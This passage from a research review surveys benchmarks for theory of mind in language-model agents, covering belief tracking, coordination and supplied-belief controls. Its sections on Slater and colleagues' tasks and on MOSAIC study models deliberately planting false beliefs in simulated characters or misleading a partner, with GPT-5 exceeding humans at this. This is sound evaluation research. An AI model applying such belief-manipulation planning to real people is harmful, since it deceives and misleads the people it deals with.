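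The questions also cover only facts that appear inside a K in the goal, which may not be the facts that decided the outcome. For example, a team might fail because nobody shared a bowl's location, yet correctly answer that Agent 2 knows the fridge is open. The reviewing models were told to favour questions about facts that matter to the task, which makes such mismatches less likely but doesn't rule them out.

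EnactToM therefore shows that the same models can do well on belief questions and badly on the tasks the questions come from, but not that an agent held a particular belief and then ignored it. To show that, researchers would have to pause a copy of the agent just before a decision and ask it about the belief the decision depends on.

### Giving somebody a belief

Some newer tests specify what the partner should end up believing. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs to produce in simulated characters without talking to them. The models could move characters and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge.

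One goal in the instructions is that Olivia is in the cafeteria and believes the laptop is in the break room, while it is really in the reception. The solution has three steps:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

This is the story of Maxi's chocolate told from the mother's point of view. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or combine two or three goals that must all hold at the end. The characters believe what they have seen and assume nothing about what happened elsewhere.

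There are 600 tasks, made from 120 goals each set in five places: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. In 440 of the tasks, somebody has to end up with a false belief. Each task was also turned into a story with questions, to compare acting with answering. A model passed a story only if it got every question right.

The percentages below follow from the paper's statistical tables.

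| | True beliefs: acting | False beliefs: acting | False beliefs: answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people. Its whole advantage came from tasks involving false beliefs, since people did about as well on those involving true ones.

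Producing true beliefs is a weak test. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, did as well as GPT-5 at it but almost never produced a false belief. Slater and colleagues argue that even a true belief requires some planning, because the character has to see the relevant events. But in the version that people played, everybody starts in the same room, so a player who makes each change in front of everyone will produce many true beliefs without thinking about who can see what. Haiku may well have done something like this.

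With false beliefs, the player has to control who sees what, so GPT-5's 79.5% means more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.1% for answering and 33.6% for acting, a gap that EnactToM would lead us to expect. GPT-5 shows no significant gap. It acted successfully on 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, and failed at acting on 62 whose questions it got right. Its wrong answers were also a poor guide to which tasks it would fail.

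The human score may be lower than people's real ability. Each of the 40 participants did 15 tasks online by dragging characters and objects around a screen. The researchers had first tried a text version like the one the models used, and people did surprisingly badly at it, apparently because the format was unfamiliar. Some of the remaining errors may also come from the interface or boredom. But the researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't pass two simple practice tasks. People's scores also varied less than GPT-5's across settings that differed only in the names of the rooms and objects.

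Every model was better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues find encouraging because deception requires false ones. This is limited reassurance, since the difference is only 8 points for GPT-5, compared with 35 for people. The researchers also point out that they measured whether a model can mislead a character when told to, not when it would choose to.

They had good reason to rule out talking, since a persuasive message may work on almost anybody. A model could therefore change a person's mind without working out what that person thinks. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes this distinction in its title, where "planning theory of mind" means the ability to plan changes in another person's mental states.

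### Guiding and misleading with a body

The characters in those tasks go wherever the model sends them, but a real partner has to be led through what it sees and hears. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested this with a treasure hunt called MOSAIC.

Two agents stand in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent, Marie, knows which one. The other, called the Participant, has to find out. They take turns for ten rounds, in which they can walk, turn and change their facial expression. In rounds 3, 6 and 9, the Participant also asks Marie a question and she answers. At the end, the box closer to the Participant opens. If both are equally close, neither opens.

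Marie is supposed to help in half of the games and mislead in the other half. The researchers also vary whether she should take the Participant's beliefs into account, which gives four conditions with 50 games each for every model. A game counts as a success if it ends as the researchers expect. They expect the Participant to find the reward unless Marie is supposed to both mislead and take the Participant's beliefs into account.

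The 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text, were all openly available and had at most 14 billion parameters. None did significantly better than chance in any condition. The only system that did was PCM-LLM, a hybrid with a hand-built component for modelling the other agent. It succeeded in 84% to 92% of games in the three conditions where the Participant should find the reward, and in 70% of games where Marie should deceive.

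Some models failed for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. With LLaVA-7B, the Participant never got closer to one box than to the other, so its score was 0% in every condition. Other models tended to walk to the same side regardless of where the reward was.

To find where the other models failed, Yan and colleagues scored Marie's signals separately from the Participant's response. The largest model, InternVL3.5-14B, played Marie fairly well. When helping, she usually walked and looked towards the right box, but the Participant's choices had almost no connection to her signals. For PCM-LLM, the connection between signals and choices, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.90 when Marie revealed the right box to −0.44 when she was deceiving.

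Even a direct statement sometimes had no effect. In one game with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, Marie said which box held the treasure and the Participant acknowledged it. But the Participant kept its record of its own preferences at zero and took a single step towards the other box.

The instructions may have contributed. The models receive much of the situation as a list of numbers. Marie, for example, has to conclude from a 41.67% preference for the light brown box that the treasure is there. Her instructions also say that her strategy should match her "theory of mind order", given as a number, which a small model could ignore because it doesn't understand the instruction. The images seem to have distracted at least one model more than they helped it. InternVL3.5-8B gave much clearer signals in the cooperative games when the researchers replaced the images with a blank picture.

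PCM-LLM's success shows that the game can be won, but not that other models need a similar component, because the same researchers designed PCM-LLM for this kind of interaction. When they trained two InternVL models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual moves, the models' signals became no more coherent. The study had no human players for comparison, and the researchers say larger models might do better.

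### Why the three results differ

GPT-5 could plan false beliefs for a whole group of characters, yet the later GPT-5.4 finished only 17.5% of EnactToM's standard tasks. Older models being less capable can't explain this, so the difference probably lies in the tasks.

| | EnactToM | Slater and colleagues | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | An arrangement of objects | A list of beliefs | Help or mislead a partner |
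| What the tested agent knows | Its own secrets and what it sees | Everything that has happened | Where the reward is |
| The partner | Acts on its own | Goes wherever the model sends it | Acts on its own |
| How beliefs can change | A few messages, or seeing objects move | Characters see objects and people move | Movement, gaze, expression and speech |
| Models | Large models of 2025 and 2026 | Six models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 | Small open models |

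Perhaps the most important difference is whether the agent is told what its partner should believe. GPT-5 was told that Olivia should believe the laptop was in the break room, and only had to find a way to bring this about. Agent 0 in EnactToM had to notice by itself, while busy with something else, that its partners needed to know about the cabinet.

The characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks also do nothing unless the model moves them, so the model always knows what each of them has seen. In EnactToM, things happen in rooms that an agent can't enter, and a partner may act on a wrong guess before a message arrives. Task selection widens the difference further, because Slater and colleagues' tasks combine basic goals more or less at random, while EnactToM's grew out of tasks that models had failed.

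Model size probably explains a good part of MOSAIC's results, since the two Haiku models also scored close to zero when they had to produce false beliefs. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Haiku models did very well with true beliefs, whereas the models in MOSAIC couldn't guide even a willing partner to a box. The MOSAIC models had to steer a body through a room, which several of them couldn't do, and read another agent's movements.

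Results from *Mind2Act World* (2026) suggest how much performance drops when a model has to decide and act at once. The benchmark involves robots handling objects, not partners' beliefs, and tests decisions, physical execution and the two combined. The best system succeeded in 52.7% of the decision tests, 39.0% of the execution tests and 12.0% of the combined tests. If success at the two were independent and the combined tasks were no harder, it should have succeeded in about 21% of the combined tests (0.527 × 0.390). EnactToM's trial run with the secrets revealed guards against tasks that are physically too hard, but not against a similar drop when an agent also has to keep track of its partners.

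One result from Juneja and colleagues bears directly on how much a stated goal matters. They relaxed the rule that secrets must not contain advice, so an agent might read that it should ask Agent 1 to open the fridge and pass the result on to Agent 2. Average success rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Agents still failed more than half the time, but the improvement suggests that noticing what a partner needs is a real part of the difficulty.

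## Supplying the correct beliefs to find where a model fails

In the EnactToM run with the picture frame, Agent 0 may have misjudged what its partners knew, or judged it correctly but not acted on it. One way to tell such explanations apart is to give a model the correct beliefs and see whether it still fails. If it does, working out the beliefs was not its only problem.

Yin and colleagues built their evaluation around this idea. They adapted two existing tasks, one using a set of office calendars and the other using the household chores of C-WAH, which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. They asked each question about the five targets from the mug example (world, access, belief, decision and execution) in a new conversation, so a wrong answer to one could not affect the next.

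Asking a question in a separate conversation also keeps it from affecting what the model does next. A reminder helped in SimpleToM, but an extra question can hurt performance. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), four language models each controlled pairs of agents in 1,000 household tasks. In some runs, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. The prompts in those runs were longer and also described the partner's possible actions, so the prediction may not be the only cause.

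### Who has learned what

In Yin and colleagues' household questions, the tested model reads a complete account of what Alice and Bob did in a house. It is in the position of somebody reading the story of Maxi's chocolate, and it has to keep what it knows apart from what Alice and Bob know. A program works out the correct answers with two rules:

H_(a,t) = Access(a, e₁ … e_t, R)  
b_(a,t) = Update(b_(a,0), H_(a,t), R)

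The access rule picks out the evidence H that person a obtained from the events up to time t, e₁ to e_t. R stands for the rules about what people can see and which messages reach them. The update rule combines H with the person's starting belief, b_(a,0), to give their current belief.

People in these houses see what is in the same room, except inside closed containers. They also learn where an object is by moving it or by receiving a message. Their beliefs then change as follows:

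- A belief stays the same until the person gets new evidence.
- A message can change a belief, even if the message is wrong.
- If a message conflicts with what the person sees at the time, they believe what they see.
- If the person searches a place and the object isn't there, its location becomes "unknown", unless they have learned of another place.

The instructions include a short example. Alice and Bob start in a library with a book on a shelf. Alice goes to the study. Bob picks up the book and carries it into the study, where Alice sees him holding it. She returns to the library, and Bob puts the book on a bench in the study.

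| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the book? | On the bench |
| What has Alice learned about its location? | On the shelf, then carried by Bob |
| What has Bob learned about its location? | On the shelf, then carried by Bob, then on the bench |
| Where does Alice think it is? | Bob is carrying it |
| Where does Bob think it is? | On the bench |

The access answers include outdated evidence, such as the book being on the shelf, while the belief answers include only what each person thinks now.

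### Two kinds of help

In a supplied-evidence control, researchers give the model a record of what each person has learned, then ask what each person believes. In the example, the record would show that Alice has learned of two locations, "on the shelf" and "carried by Bob", and the model would have to infer which one she still believes. If this help raises the model's score, the model had been losing track of who learned what. Any remaining mistakes mean it also has trouble inferring current beliefs from evidence.

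In a supplied-belief control, the evaluator tells the model that Alice thinks Bob is carrying the book, then asks it for a decision. The model doesn't have to work out anyone's beliefs, so this tests whether it can use them. Juneja and colleagues' trial run with every secret revealed is a rougher version of this control, because the agents also receive facts about the house.

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) had already told eight models who had perceived each sentence or remark in written stories. This help made little difference to most of the models' scores, and they still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones.

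The newer models in Yin and colleagues' study benefited much more. The table shows the percentage of the 2,852 household beliefs that they got right. The three Qwen models range from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

| Model | Story only | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 99.9 |
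| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7 | 99.6 |

Most of Claude's improvement came from the 1,159 cases where a person did not know an object's location. Claude answered "unknown" in 561 of these cases from the story alone, and in 983 with the evidence supplied. Without the evidence, it had apparently been attributing knowledge to people who had no way of getting it.

With the evidence supplied, Qwen-9B became much better at recognising when somebody's belief matched the world (1,324 correct answers, up from 851) but worse at recognising when somebody didn't know (585, down from 851). This decline is not visible in the average. The model may have started picking a location from the list too often.

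The models' remaining mistakes also differed. Given only the story, Claude was wrong in 35.7% of cases where a person had learned nothing new and should have kept an old belief, but in only 7.6% of cases where the belief should have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol's error rates were 4.4% and 15.9%, respectively. Claude updated people's beliefs too readily and GPT-6.1 Sol not readily enough, a difference that a single score for beliefs would not show.

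### From a correct belief to a finished chore

The simplest decision question names a person and an object and asks where that person would go to fetch it. With the beliefs supplied, five models answered correctly at all 218 selected moments, and Qwen-9B did so at 216. This test is easy because the prompt already contains the answer. The model has to choose between where the person believes the object is and where it really is, both of which are in the prompt, but it does not have to plan.

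Without being given the correct beliefs, the models got between 66.5% and 87.6% of the choices right. GPT-6.1 Sol made 183 correct choices, but in 70 of those cases its table of beliefs contained errors. Gemini made 30 wrong choices, 26 of them despite a flawless table, so most of its mistakes involved beliefs that it could report correctly in a separate conversation.

In a longer test, the model directed Alice and Bob until they finished their chores or ran out of time. It could make at most 20 decisions, each time assigning jobs, having one person message the other, or sending someone to explore. It could tell Alice to fetch an object only from where she believed it was. If she was wrong, the model had to send her to look or have Bob tell her where it was.

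The table shows how many of 40 household tasks each model completed.

| Model | Story only | Beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 40 |

Qwen-27B gained the most, which suggests that tracking beliefs was part of its difficulty. It still failed a quarter of the tasks when given the correct beliefs. Qwen-4B answered all 218 supplied-belief questions correctly but completed only 8 of the 40 tasks.

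We can learn almost nothing about theory of mind from Qwen-9B's failures. In 35 of the 40 tasks, it never assigned anyone a job, whether or not it was given the correct beliefs. It issued more than 1,600 exploration commands in each condition, so Alice and Bob kept looking around the house and rarely got any work done.

Claude completed one fewer task with the beliefs supplied. It had failed only two tasks without them, so it could have gained at most two, and a difference of one task could easily be chance. Each model attempted each task once per condition, with one fixed random seed, so even Qwen-27B's gain of eight tasks should be checked with repeated runs. The Qwen models ran with reasoning mode off, while the other three models ran with it on, so the table is not a fair comparison between the two groups.

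Yin and colleagues also ran three simple programs on all 43 of their household set-ups. A program that relied first on what each person believed completed 42, while one that relied first on the true locations completed 13. So a coordinator that ignores beliefs does much worse on these tasks. But a program that sent people exploring first completed 39, using 14% more steps in total than the belief-based one. Exploring gives people the information they lack, so a coordinator can do well without working out in advance what they have missed.

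### Why use calendars?

Researchers can tell from a household task whether the chores got done, but they can't easily tell whether a plan was the best one for someone with mistaken beliefs. Yin and colleagues therefore added calendar tasks, where a program can check this. The calendar half is not embodied, since nobody moves through a space or handles objects.

The tasks come from *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), in which AI assistants with private calendars negotiate meeting times. Yin and colleagues turned these negotiations into written stories. In each story, five people announce their calendars to the group. Two of them then learn that one of their movable commitments is now fixed, and each tells either everyone or only one colleague. The model has to identify what each person believes about all five calendars and what schedule each would propose.

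The paper illustrates this with a smaller example. A, B and C want to find the earliest time they can all meet. They first agree that everyone is free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. Then B can no longer make 14:00 and tells only A. C can no longer make 15:00 and also tells only A.

| Person | Times they know are ruled out | Correct proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14:00 and 15:00 | 16:00 |
| B | 14:00 | 15:00 |
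| C | 15:00 | 14:00 |

Only 16:00 would actually work. A model that answered 16:00 for everyone would solve the scheduling problem but be wrong about B and C, because neither has a reason to skip the earlier time.

In the real tasks, each calendar has 16 slots. A slot can be free, hold a commitment that the person can move at a certain cost, or hold one that is fixed. There are five meetings, and any two share a participant, so all five need different slots. That leaves 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 524,160 possible schedules. A solver finds the cheapest one for each person's beliefs by minimising:

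Total cost for person a = Σ c_a(m, s_m), summed over meetings m = 1 to 5

Here s_m is the slot for meeting m, and c_a(m, s_m) is the effort person a believes it would take to clear that slot for every attendee. If a believes that an attendee has a fixed commitment then, the slot is ruled out. The program can therefore check whether a plan is consistent with what a knows, whether it takes the least effort of all such plans, and whether it would work in reality.

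### One story, two inconsistent answers

In one test story, B learns that a commitment in slot 8 is fixed and tells only D. When asked what each character believed, Qwen-27B answered as if everyone had heard. It got 397 of the 400 entries right, and the three errors were the beliefs it gave for A, C and E about slot 8.

In a separate conversation, the model had to write everyone's plans. It put a meeting in slot 8 for A, C and E, which was optimal given their belief that B could still move the commitment. But it proposed the same plan for B, who knew it was impossible. In one conversation, Qwen-27B credited A with news that A had not heard, and in the other it planned for B as if B had not heard that news. The two inputs presented the story in different formats, which may have contributed to the inconsistency.

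### Where Claude lost its points

Claude got 455 sets of beliefs right but wrote only 309 optimal plans, which looks like a clear case of a model knowing the correct beliefs and failing to use them when planning. In the same 91 stories, however, Qwen-9B wrote 227 optimal plans while getting only 66 sets of beliefs right.

Supplying the beliefs helps explain Claude's gap. The table shows how many of 335 plans were optimal, from 67 stories that every model completed in all three conditions. "In symbols" means the model received the beliefs as compact lists instead of sentences.

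| Model | Story only | Beliefs in words | Beliefs in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44 | 107 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 182 | 177 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 299 | 280 | 302 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 232 | 259 | 283 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 335 | 335 | 335 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 271 | 261 | 283 |

Claude produced 51 more optimal plans when it was given the correct beliefs, even though it could already report those beliefs almost perfectly. It may have lost track of some beliefs when it also had to plan, but 24 of the extra plans came from replacing words with symbols. Supplying the correct beliefs therefore changes both what the model knows and how easy the problem is to read, so a higher score does not measure only how hard it is to infer beliefs.

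When the beliefs were supplied in words, the number of Claude's plans that broke a known constraint or were otherwise unusable fell from 65 to 33. The number that were workable but cost more than necessary rose from 38 to 43. The supplied beliefs helped Claude avoid impossible slots but didn't help it find the lowest-cost schedule. Qwen-9B also improved in a way that its count of optimal plans doesn't show. Its workable plans rose from 192 to 237, but nearly all the extra ones cost more than necessary.

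These comparisons exclude any story for which one of the models did not finish its answer. Qwen-9B completed only 109 of the 180 story-only planning requests, so the 67 stories compared may be easier than the full set.

### Could a model pass without taking anyone's perspective?

Yin and colleagues tested their own scores with two shortcuts. The first was the one mentioned earlier, copying the true calendars into everybody's beliefs. In each private story, the five people hold 5 × 80 = 400 beliefs about individual slots. The two people whose commitments changed each miss the other's news, and two others miss both changes, which makes 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 outdated beliefs. The colleague who heard from both has none. Copying the true calendars therefore gives these scores:

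Individual beliefs = 394 ÷ 400 = 98.5%  
People with every belief correct = 1 ÷ 5 = 20.0%

This is why the researchers count a calendar answer as correct only if all 80 of a person's beliefs are right. The household tables are less vulnerable to copying, because only about half of their beliefs match the world. Copying the true locations would score 50.7%, which is still slightly better than Qwen-4B scored from the story.

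The second shortcut was to find the cheapest plan for the true calendars and propose it for everyone. In 466 of 485 cases, this was also the cheapest plan according to the beliefs of the person in question. Someone who hasn't heard that a commitment is fixed thinks it can still move, but this changes their cheapest plan only if using that slot would save money. In the public stories, everyone knows everything, so the two plans always cost the same.

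That leaves only 19 cases, from six calendar tasks, in which taking the person's perspective leads to a better plan. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen-27B got 13, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each. Qwen-4B and Qwen-9B got none, although Qwen-9B had written optimal plans in 252 of the 485 cases. Cases from the same task share most of their calendars, so the 19 cases are closer to six independent tests than to 19.

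The overlap affects how we should interpret Claude's gap. Claude failed to find the optimal plan in 151 of the 485 cases, and only 9 were among the 19. In the other 142, it could have ignored everyone's perspective and still been marked correct by scheduling the meetings well enough. Some of those failures may still be mistakes about what people knew, like Qwen-27B's plan for B. But Claude also missed 52 of 335 plans when it had the correct beliefs in symbols, so many were probably ordinary scheduling mistakes. The researchers could reduce this overlap by choosing hidden changes that always alter the optimal plan.

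### Random beliefs and a model's own beliefs

Yin and colleagues did not test what happens when the supplied beliefs are wrong, so any improvement could come from a more helpful prompt structure rather than from what the beliefs say. *EpiAgent* (2026) includes such a test, though in bargaining and poker. It gave a small trained model a random guess about its opponent's playing style, the model's own inference, or the truth. In one of the two poker roles, the average rewards were 0.049, 0.181 and 0.232, respectively, and the order was the same in the other role and in bargaining. So the content of the belief mattered, at least for a model trained to act on this kind of information. A playing style is also simpler than a belief about where something is.

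Another option is to use the model's own estimates. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) does this in a game based on Overcooked. It counts how often an agent does something outdated, duplicated or unhelpful when it has correctly estimated a teammate's skill. This "belief-action gap rate" compares an estimate with an action at the same moment, which EnactToM's questions at the end of a run can't do. However, choosing a good action may also be easiest at the moments when the agent's estimate is right.

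### When the hidden fact is a physical limit

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison for robots that carry things together. In its simulations, one robot has a hidden limitation, such as a joint that turns slowly. A helper watches it carry an object with another robot, then takes the other robot's place and has to steer the object around obstacles.

Watching is not always enough to reveal the limitation. A robot that never turns a joint quickly may be unable to do so, or may not have needed to. Its partner may also have compensated for the problem. The researchers therefore score each possible limitation by how well it explains the movements of both robots:

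P(limit | movements) ∝ P(movements of both robots | limit) × P(limit)

This works like inverse planning, but it infers a physical limit instead of a goal and a belief. For two robot arms on fixed bases, using both robots' movements cut the average error from 0.043 to 0.019 after eight demonstrations.

The table shows how many of 27 trials with obstacles succeeded. All three versions used the same planning method.

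| Setting | No information about the limits | Inferred limits | True limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Two arms on fixed bases | 0 | 23 | 24 |
| Two arms on moving bases | 7 | 17 | 19 |

Knowing the limits helped a great deal, and inferred limits were nearly as useful as true ones. With moving bases, 8 of the 27 trials failed even when the helper knew the exact limits. Better inference could not have prevented those failures, so planning was the larger remaining problem in that setting.

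These limits, though, don't depend on what the partner has seen or been told, so the helper never has to consider the partner's beliefs. They are more like the different tools in MindCraft than Maxi's false belief about where his chocolate is. The task shows how to separate inference from planning, but a robot could do well at it without any theory of mind.

The conditions also made the inference easier. The helper knew the goal, saw everything, and chose from a fixed list of possible limits that included the right one. It also assumed that the robots chose their movements using the same formula that the researchers had used to generate the demonstrations. A person with a sore shoulder would be less predictable. The 27 trials in each setting covered only three limits and three tasks, with three random seeds for each combination, so differences of one or two trials between using inferred and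 true limits could easily be due to chance.

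## Where the labels come from and what they cannot settle

A supplied-belief control works only if the supplied beliefs are correct. Yin and colleagues could be sure of theirs because the rules assign every belief their simulated Alice and Bob hold. With a human partner, researchers have to ask the person, ask an onlooker, or infer the belief from what happened. Belief labels come from five main sources.

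| Source | What researchers record | What they assume | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports during the task | A participant's answers or spoken thoughts | People know what they believe and say so | Asking changes what they think about, or no answer fits |
| Later reports | A participant's account of their own earlier actions | People remember what they were thinking | They forget, or think of a sensible reason afterwards |
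| Outside annotators | An onlooker's judgement from a transcript or video | Words and behaviour reveal beliefs | The onlooker knows too much, or misses what nobody said |
| Rules applied to a log | What each agent saw and was told | Agents believe all of this and nothing else | Agents forget, overlook, doubt or infer things |
| Predicted outcomes | How the task ended | A certain kind of reasoning leads to a certain result | An agent gets that result by luck, or reasons well and gets another |

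### Answers given during the task

Bara and colleagues call the MindCraft players' answers "true representations of their beliefs", rather than stand-ins for events in the game. This is the main attraction of self-reports. If B was looking straight at A but thinking about something else, B's answer can reveal that B missed the blue wool, while a log of who could see what would not.

However, the questions can influence the players. A pop-up about whether A knows how to make yellow wool may give B the idea of offering A the recipe. Players also learn to expect the questions and may watch their partner more closely than in an ordinary game. Bara and colleagues did not compare games with and without pop-ups, so some of the rise in agreement over a game may come from the questions.

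The answer "maybe" covers several states of mind. B might choose it after seeing A gather the ingredients, after hearing A say the wool was finished and doubting it, or without ever having thought about the wool. A good partner would respond differently in each case, but the label is the same.

Players matched their partners' answers only moderately, with F1 scores of 46 to 67 out of 100. Some of the mismatches probably come from players misreporting their own beliefs, which limits how well any model can score. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let a be the share of cases in which a model is right about a player's real belief, and e the share in which the player reports that belief wrongly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated:

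Expected score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If players misreport their beliefs 15% of the time, a model that is always right about those beliefs scores 85%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 81.5%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 74.5%, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 7. A model near the human score may therefore be near the limit of what the labels can measure. Researchers could roughly estimate the misreporting rate by asking some players the same question about themselves twice, in different words.

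Another way to get reports during a task is to have people think aloud. For the master's thesis *Investigating Theory of Mind Capabilities in Multimodal Large Language Models*, van Groenestijn (2024) had 13 people move objects around a simulated house while saying what was on their minds. In half of the rounds, the objects were no longer where the participants had left them. Someone who came back to the stove for a box of crackers and found the box gone would probably say so without a pop-up about the crackers to prompt them, which would show both that their belief had changed and when.

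Talking may alter how people think, although van Groenestijn cites research suggesting that it doesn't have to. People also tend not to say what seems obvious to them. The thesis used the 94 recordings to compare three models' lists of belief changes with one another, which can show whether the models agree but not whether they are right.

### Answers given afterwards

In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected reports during and after a task. They had 25 pairs of people do the Map Task, in which a guide has a map with a route marked on it. The guide uses text chat to help a follower draw the same route on a map that shows only the landmarks. In 13 of the pairs, the guide could also see the drawing as the follower made it.

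The task paused after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the route, and participants spoke for 10 to 20 seconds about the team's goal, their partner's intentions and their own reasoning. Afterwards, they reviewed everything they had typed, drawn or erased, which came to 2,987 actions, or about 60 per person. For each action, they explained aloud why they had done it and answered four multiple-choice questions, including one about whether they had thought their partner understood.

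Asking afterwards doesn't interrupt anyone, and it gives a label for every action. But people may forget what they were thinking or invent a tidy reason, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. To check for this, they compared 139 answers from the pauses with the same person's later explanations of the actions around that time, using a language model to score how similar the texts were in meaning. The average score was 0.43 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.33 when the later explanations came from other participants at the same stage of the task.

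The difference is statistically significant, but the check was not independent. The review screen showed participants the nearest answer they had given during the task as a reminder, so they could have repeated it. People also tend to reuse the same words, and each pair had its own conversation to refer to. The later reports evidently contain something specific to each person, but that could be either a style of speaking or a memory. Hiding the earlier answers from half of the participants would have made a better test.

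A person can accurately report feeling understood even when their partner has not understood. When the guide could see the drawing, participants said for about 67% of actions that their partner understood and was on the same page, and for about 52% when the guide could not. But the finished routes were no more accurate when the guide could see the drawing (65%) than when the guide could not (67%).

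Models can also look perceptive by predicting the most common answer, "understood", which participants gave for about 65% of actions in the test sessions. Four models without extra training correctly predicted a follower's answers 67% to 76% of the time, after seeing that follower's earlier answers. A program that always predicted "understood" might have done nearly as well.

### Onlookers with and without a video

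An onlooker can label people's beliefs without asking them what they believe. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, did this for six recorded searches containing 1,142 utterances. In each search, one person looked around a building for coloured boxes while a director elsewhere gave instructions from an incomplete map. The two could communicate only by voice.

After every utterance, two annotators wrote down what the searcher and the director each believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz call this running record a trace. They collected one set of traces from the transcripts alone and another made with video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen. They treated the second set as the ground truth.

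These labels are still inferences. The video can show that the searcher is in room 3 with a pink box in view, but not that the searcher noticed it. The director can't see the box, but an annotator who has seen it may too readily assume that the director knows about it.

The two annotators worked separately and then settled their differences by discussion, so their final agreement was 100%. That figure doesn't measure how often they disagreed before the discussion, which we need to know to judge how clear the beliefs were.

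Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree 80% of the time but would agree 68% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. In NegotiationToM, annotators read conversations in which people bargained over food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and labelled what each person wanted and what they thought the other wanted. Kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

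Agreement this high shows that the annotators read the conversations in much the same way, but not that the bargainers held the beliefs attributed to them. In the example Chan and colleagues print, each person's supposed belief about the other matches the preferences the other has expressed so far, whereas real bargainers may suspect each other of exaggerating.

### When a model marks the answers

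Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also had o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma write traces from the transcripts. Language models then compared every transcript-only trace with the trace made with video and listed the discrepancies. The researchers checked these lists for one dialogue.

| Who wrote the trace | Who judged it | Discrepancies listed | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 (88%) |
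| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 (73%) |
| People without the video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 (52%) |

Nearly half of the discrepancies that Claude reported in the human trace were false positives. Before the check, the human trace seemed about as good as the o3-mini and Gemma traces. When only confirmed discrepancies are counted, it is by far the best of the four. Even the corrected counts are incomplete, because the check did not cover discrepancies that the judges missed.

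In the main result, which covers all six dialogues, the judges listed nearly 1,600 discrepancies for people and about 1,250 each for o3-mini and Gemma. If the judges were as unreliable on the other five dialogues, people would do better than both models. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge the problem and recommend using one separate judge for people and models.

One of their categories, "belief contradiction", is also puzzling. They define it as a case in which the searcher and the director hold opposing beliefs about the same thing. If the searcher has found the green box in room 3 while the director still thinks it is in room 2, a perfect trace should contain that contradiction, but a judge who followed the definition literally would count it as an error.

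### A label for each speaker

A scheme can avoid this by giving each partner a separate label. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) labels 128 spoken conversations this way. They come from the original Map Task, where the two maps also have slightly different landmarks. For each mention of a landmark, the paper records which one the speaker meant and which one the listener understood.

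In one conversation, the guide's map has two places called "vast meadow", but the follower's has only the upper one.

| Moment | Guide means | Follower understands | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower asks about a vast meadow, and the guide confirms | Lower meadow | Upper meadow | Misunderstood |
| The follower describes where it is, and the guide accepts this | Upper meadow | Upper meadow | Aligned |
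| The guide mentions a vast meadow again | Lower meadow | Can't place it | Pending |

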